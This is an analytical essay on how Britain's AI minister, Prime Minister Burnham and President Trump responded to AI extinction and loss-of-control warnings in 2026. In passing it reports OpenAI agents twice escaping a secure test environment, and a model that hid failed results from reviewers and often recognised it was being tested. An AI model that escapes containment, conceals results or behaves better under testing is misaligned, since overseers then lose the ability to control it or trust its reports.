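On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again the previous weekend, and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Anyone who became more worried in the last week of September could have been responding to this new evidence about the technology, to Coxon, or to both.

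### Three statements by the AI minister

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, spoke about the danger twice around this time and again in December. On 28 September, at the Labour Party's annual conference, he told Ahmed that when people in AI companies say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". He wanted countries to strengthen their defences and said testing AI systems was useful but "clearly insufficient". But he was "much more focused" on cyberattacks, and also mentioned biological and chemical risks and AI systems that go beyond their instructions. He said the "logical loops" needed to turn any of this into a threat to humanity's existence were "quite significant and severe".

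On 1 October, Narayan said there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and that the government needed a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

On 2 December the AI minister suggested that he was worried about AI causing human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). *Ai Apocalypse* (Powell, 2026) quotes him on Times Radio as "incredibly worried".

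In late September, when Coxon's warning was widely reported, Narayan was telling people that the argument for extinction needed several doubtful steps. This does not fit well with a simple theory of availability, which predicts that his concern would have followed the headlines about extinction and been highest then. His remark about doomerism could even be the kind of reaction against exaggerated warnings that Sunstein described.

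By December, a cyberattack had also disrupted the government department that pays benefits and pensions, and the AI Security Institute had sent the prime minister a serious warning about control of AI. Two days before Narayan spoke on the radio, the prime minister had repeated that warning in public. The attack would fit an explanation based on availability, the institute's letter one based on new evidence, and Burnham's public statement one based on incentives. British ministers are expected to support the government's position in public, so a minister still complaining about doomerism that week would have seemed to contradict him.

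It is also possible that Narayan's view hardly changed. Someone can think an argument for extinction needs several unlikely steps and still be very worried by its conclusion. If each of three steps had a one-in-five chance, given the ones before, the chance of all three would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Counting only people now alive, that is an expected loss of 64 million lives. Narayan gave no probability on any of these occasions, so the record can't show whether he revised his estimate or only described it differently.

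### Burnham's evidence of 30 November

Burnham gave his own warning to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling, and that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point".

He relied on a four-page letter from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the AI Security Institute's director and research director, dated the day before. Its main conclusion, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after the acceleration had begun. Wiener's case for precaution rests on a similar worry about learning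 too late.

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the letter contained detailed technical evidence. AI led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February and 26% by August. The institute had also tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. A system that can recognise a test might behave better during the test than afterwards.

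Reading this would give an official who followed the evidence good reason to become more concerned. But Burnham had also just dealt with the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced some services offline the week before. He told the committee that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators did not yet know who they were. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

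The attack and the letter support different conclusions. Criminals or a hostile state using AI to break into a computer system are doing what people have long done, only faster, so the attack is weak evidence about whether AI will escape human control. The letter was about control, but it was less dramatic and harder to explain to voters. Burnham presented the two together, and because they came within about a week of each other, nobody can tell from the dates which one moved him.

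Even the letter may not have led to the policy. Burnham's main proposal was the "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI that he hopes to reach when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In September, Narayan had already said that Britain wanted to use its G20 presidency to bring countries together and shape common principles, and Burnham had told the United Nations that Britain could be an honest broker. A government also can't easily invent an international compact and a new cabinet committee in a day. The letter and the attack probably made the plan more urgent and easier to announce, rather than causing it.

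Very little in Burnham's evidence suggests probability neglect. He repeated the institute's statement that it was highly uncertain, said it was not "all doom", told MPs he didn't want to be alarmist, and did not propose a ban. But the conclusion he quoted included no probability, and he offered none, so MPs could not judge whether his response was proportionate to the risk.

### Whether British action matched the words

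*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the measures Burnham announced. The table shows which danger each measure mainly addresses and whether it requires AI developers to do anything.

| Measure | Main danger | New duty for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Loss of control and misuse | None unless countries agree to one |
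| Proposed international safety standards | Loss of control and misuse | None, since they are for discussion |
| Request for companies to be open about risks | Loss of control and misuse | None, since it is voluntary |
| Cabinet committee chaired by Burnham | All, as well as AI's benefits | None |
| Investigation of the attack and review of departments' defences | Cyberattacks | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Cyberattacks | Security rules for data centres, but no limits on building AI |
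| £500 million in the Budget | Cyberattacks and unsafe AI | None |

The measures against cyberattacks are more definite than those against loss of control. The bill would require essential services such as energy and water companies to meet tougher security rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours. For loss of control, Burnham asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with testing. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the prevention of misuse, but G20 leaders will not meet under British leadership until November 2027. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long.

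Each explanation can account for this difference. Cyberattacks are easier to picture, and one had just happened. Voters notice when the benefits system stops working. A government also has more power over its own computers than over research in California, so starting there may be sensible.

That last defence is only partly convincing, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Parliament could regulate it without waiting for the G20. The government could also have added emergency powers to the cybersecurity bill, as Sobel's amendment proposed in March. Its own amendment only commits it to reviewing whether the new rules should cover public services. These modest steps make more sense if Burnham thinks there is only a small chance that AI will soon slip out of human control, or if he wants to avoid driving companies away.

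The government's spending is the best sign that its concern is more than talk. The £500 million comes on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review, though it also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The letter of 29 November can't have been the reason for this spending, because the Budget came before Burnham's evidence.

### Trump between "hoax" and "guardrails"

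President Trump heard many of the same warnings and reacted differently. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, he said that he had no concerns about extinction. He worried that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it lost the AI race, and he put the American lead over China at about a year, Constantin reports. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In a social media post that month, quoted in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

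His tone then softened. After a summit with China later in September, the US government announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

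By 19 November Trump was more guarded. He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

If availability had been guiding Trump, his concern should have risen in the days after Coxon's warning, but he was most dismissive then. He could have been slow to react, and the second escape of OpenAI's agents may have raised his concern by October. Probability neglect doesn't explain his views on extinction any better, but it could describe his fear of China. He called losing the race "a very bad position" without saying how likely it was or what he would risk to avoid it. Officials worry about two worst cases, foreign domination and extinction, and he seems to have based his plans on the first.

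Electoral incentives fit the dates better. Public alarm was growing, congressional elections were due on 3 November, and Trump became more open to safety measures in the weeks before them. About two weeks after the vote, he was rejecting robust regulation. However, the evidence is thin, because it comes from a single election and his dealings with China or undisclosed advice from officials could have produced the same sequence.

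Another possibility is that Trump changed his words more than his views. He would accept guardrails only if they let America keep its lead, which is compatible with opposing robust regulation. His administration had opposed global AI governance since at least February, and in September the White House was reportedly warning G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new rules, according to Ahmed. A task force and talks with China need not conflict with that opposition, because neither obliges American companies to slow down.

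American spending also suggests less concern. ABC News reports that the US counterpart of the AI Security Institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. That would put the British figure at about $80 million, from a much smaller economy. The gap could reflect different beliefs about the danger, but it also affects the evidence each leader receives. Burnham had a well-funded team of government scientists to send him test results and a frank letter. A president with a weaker team may receive less evidence, in which case his lack of concern would partly result from earlier funding decisions.

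Other American officials responded more strongly. Members of both parties called for new laws, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). These officials had seen much the same news as Trump, so a bias that everyone shares can't by itself explain why they disagreed with him. Differences in incentives, beliefs about AI or fear of China must be part of the reason.

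Burnham's proposals now depend partly on Trump's cooperation. The AI Security Institute is due to publish its suggested standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the United States rejects the standards, Burnham will have to decide whether the danger he described justifies binding rules in Britain alone.
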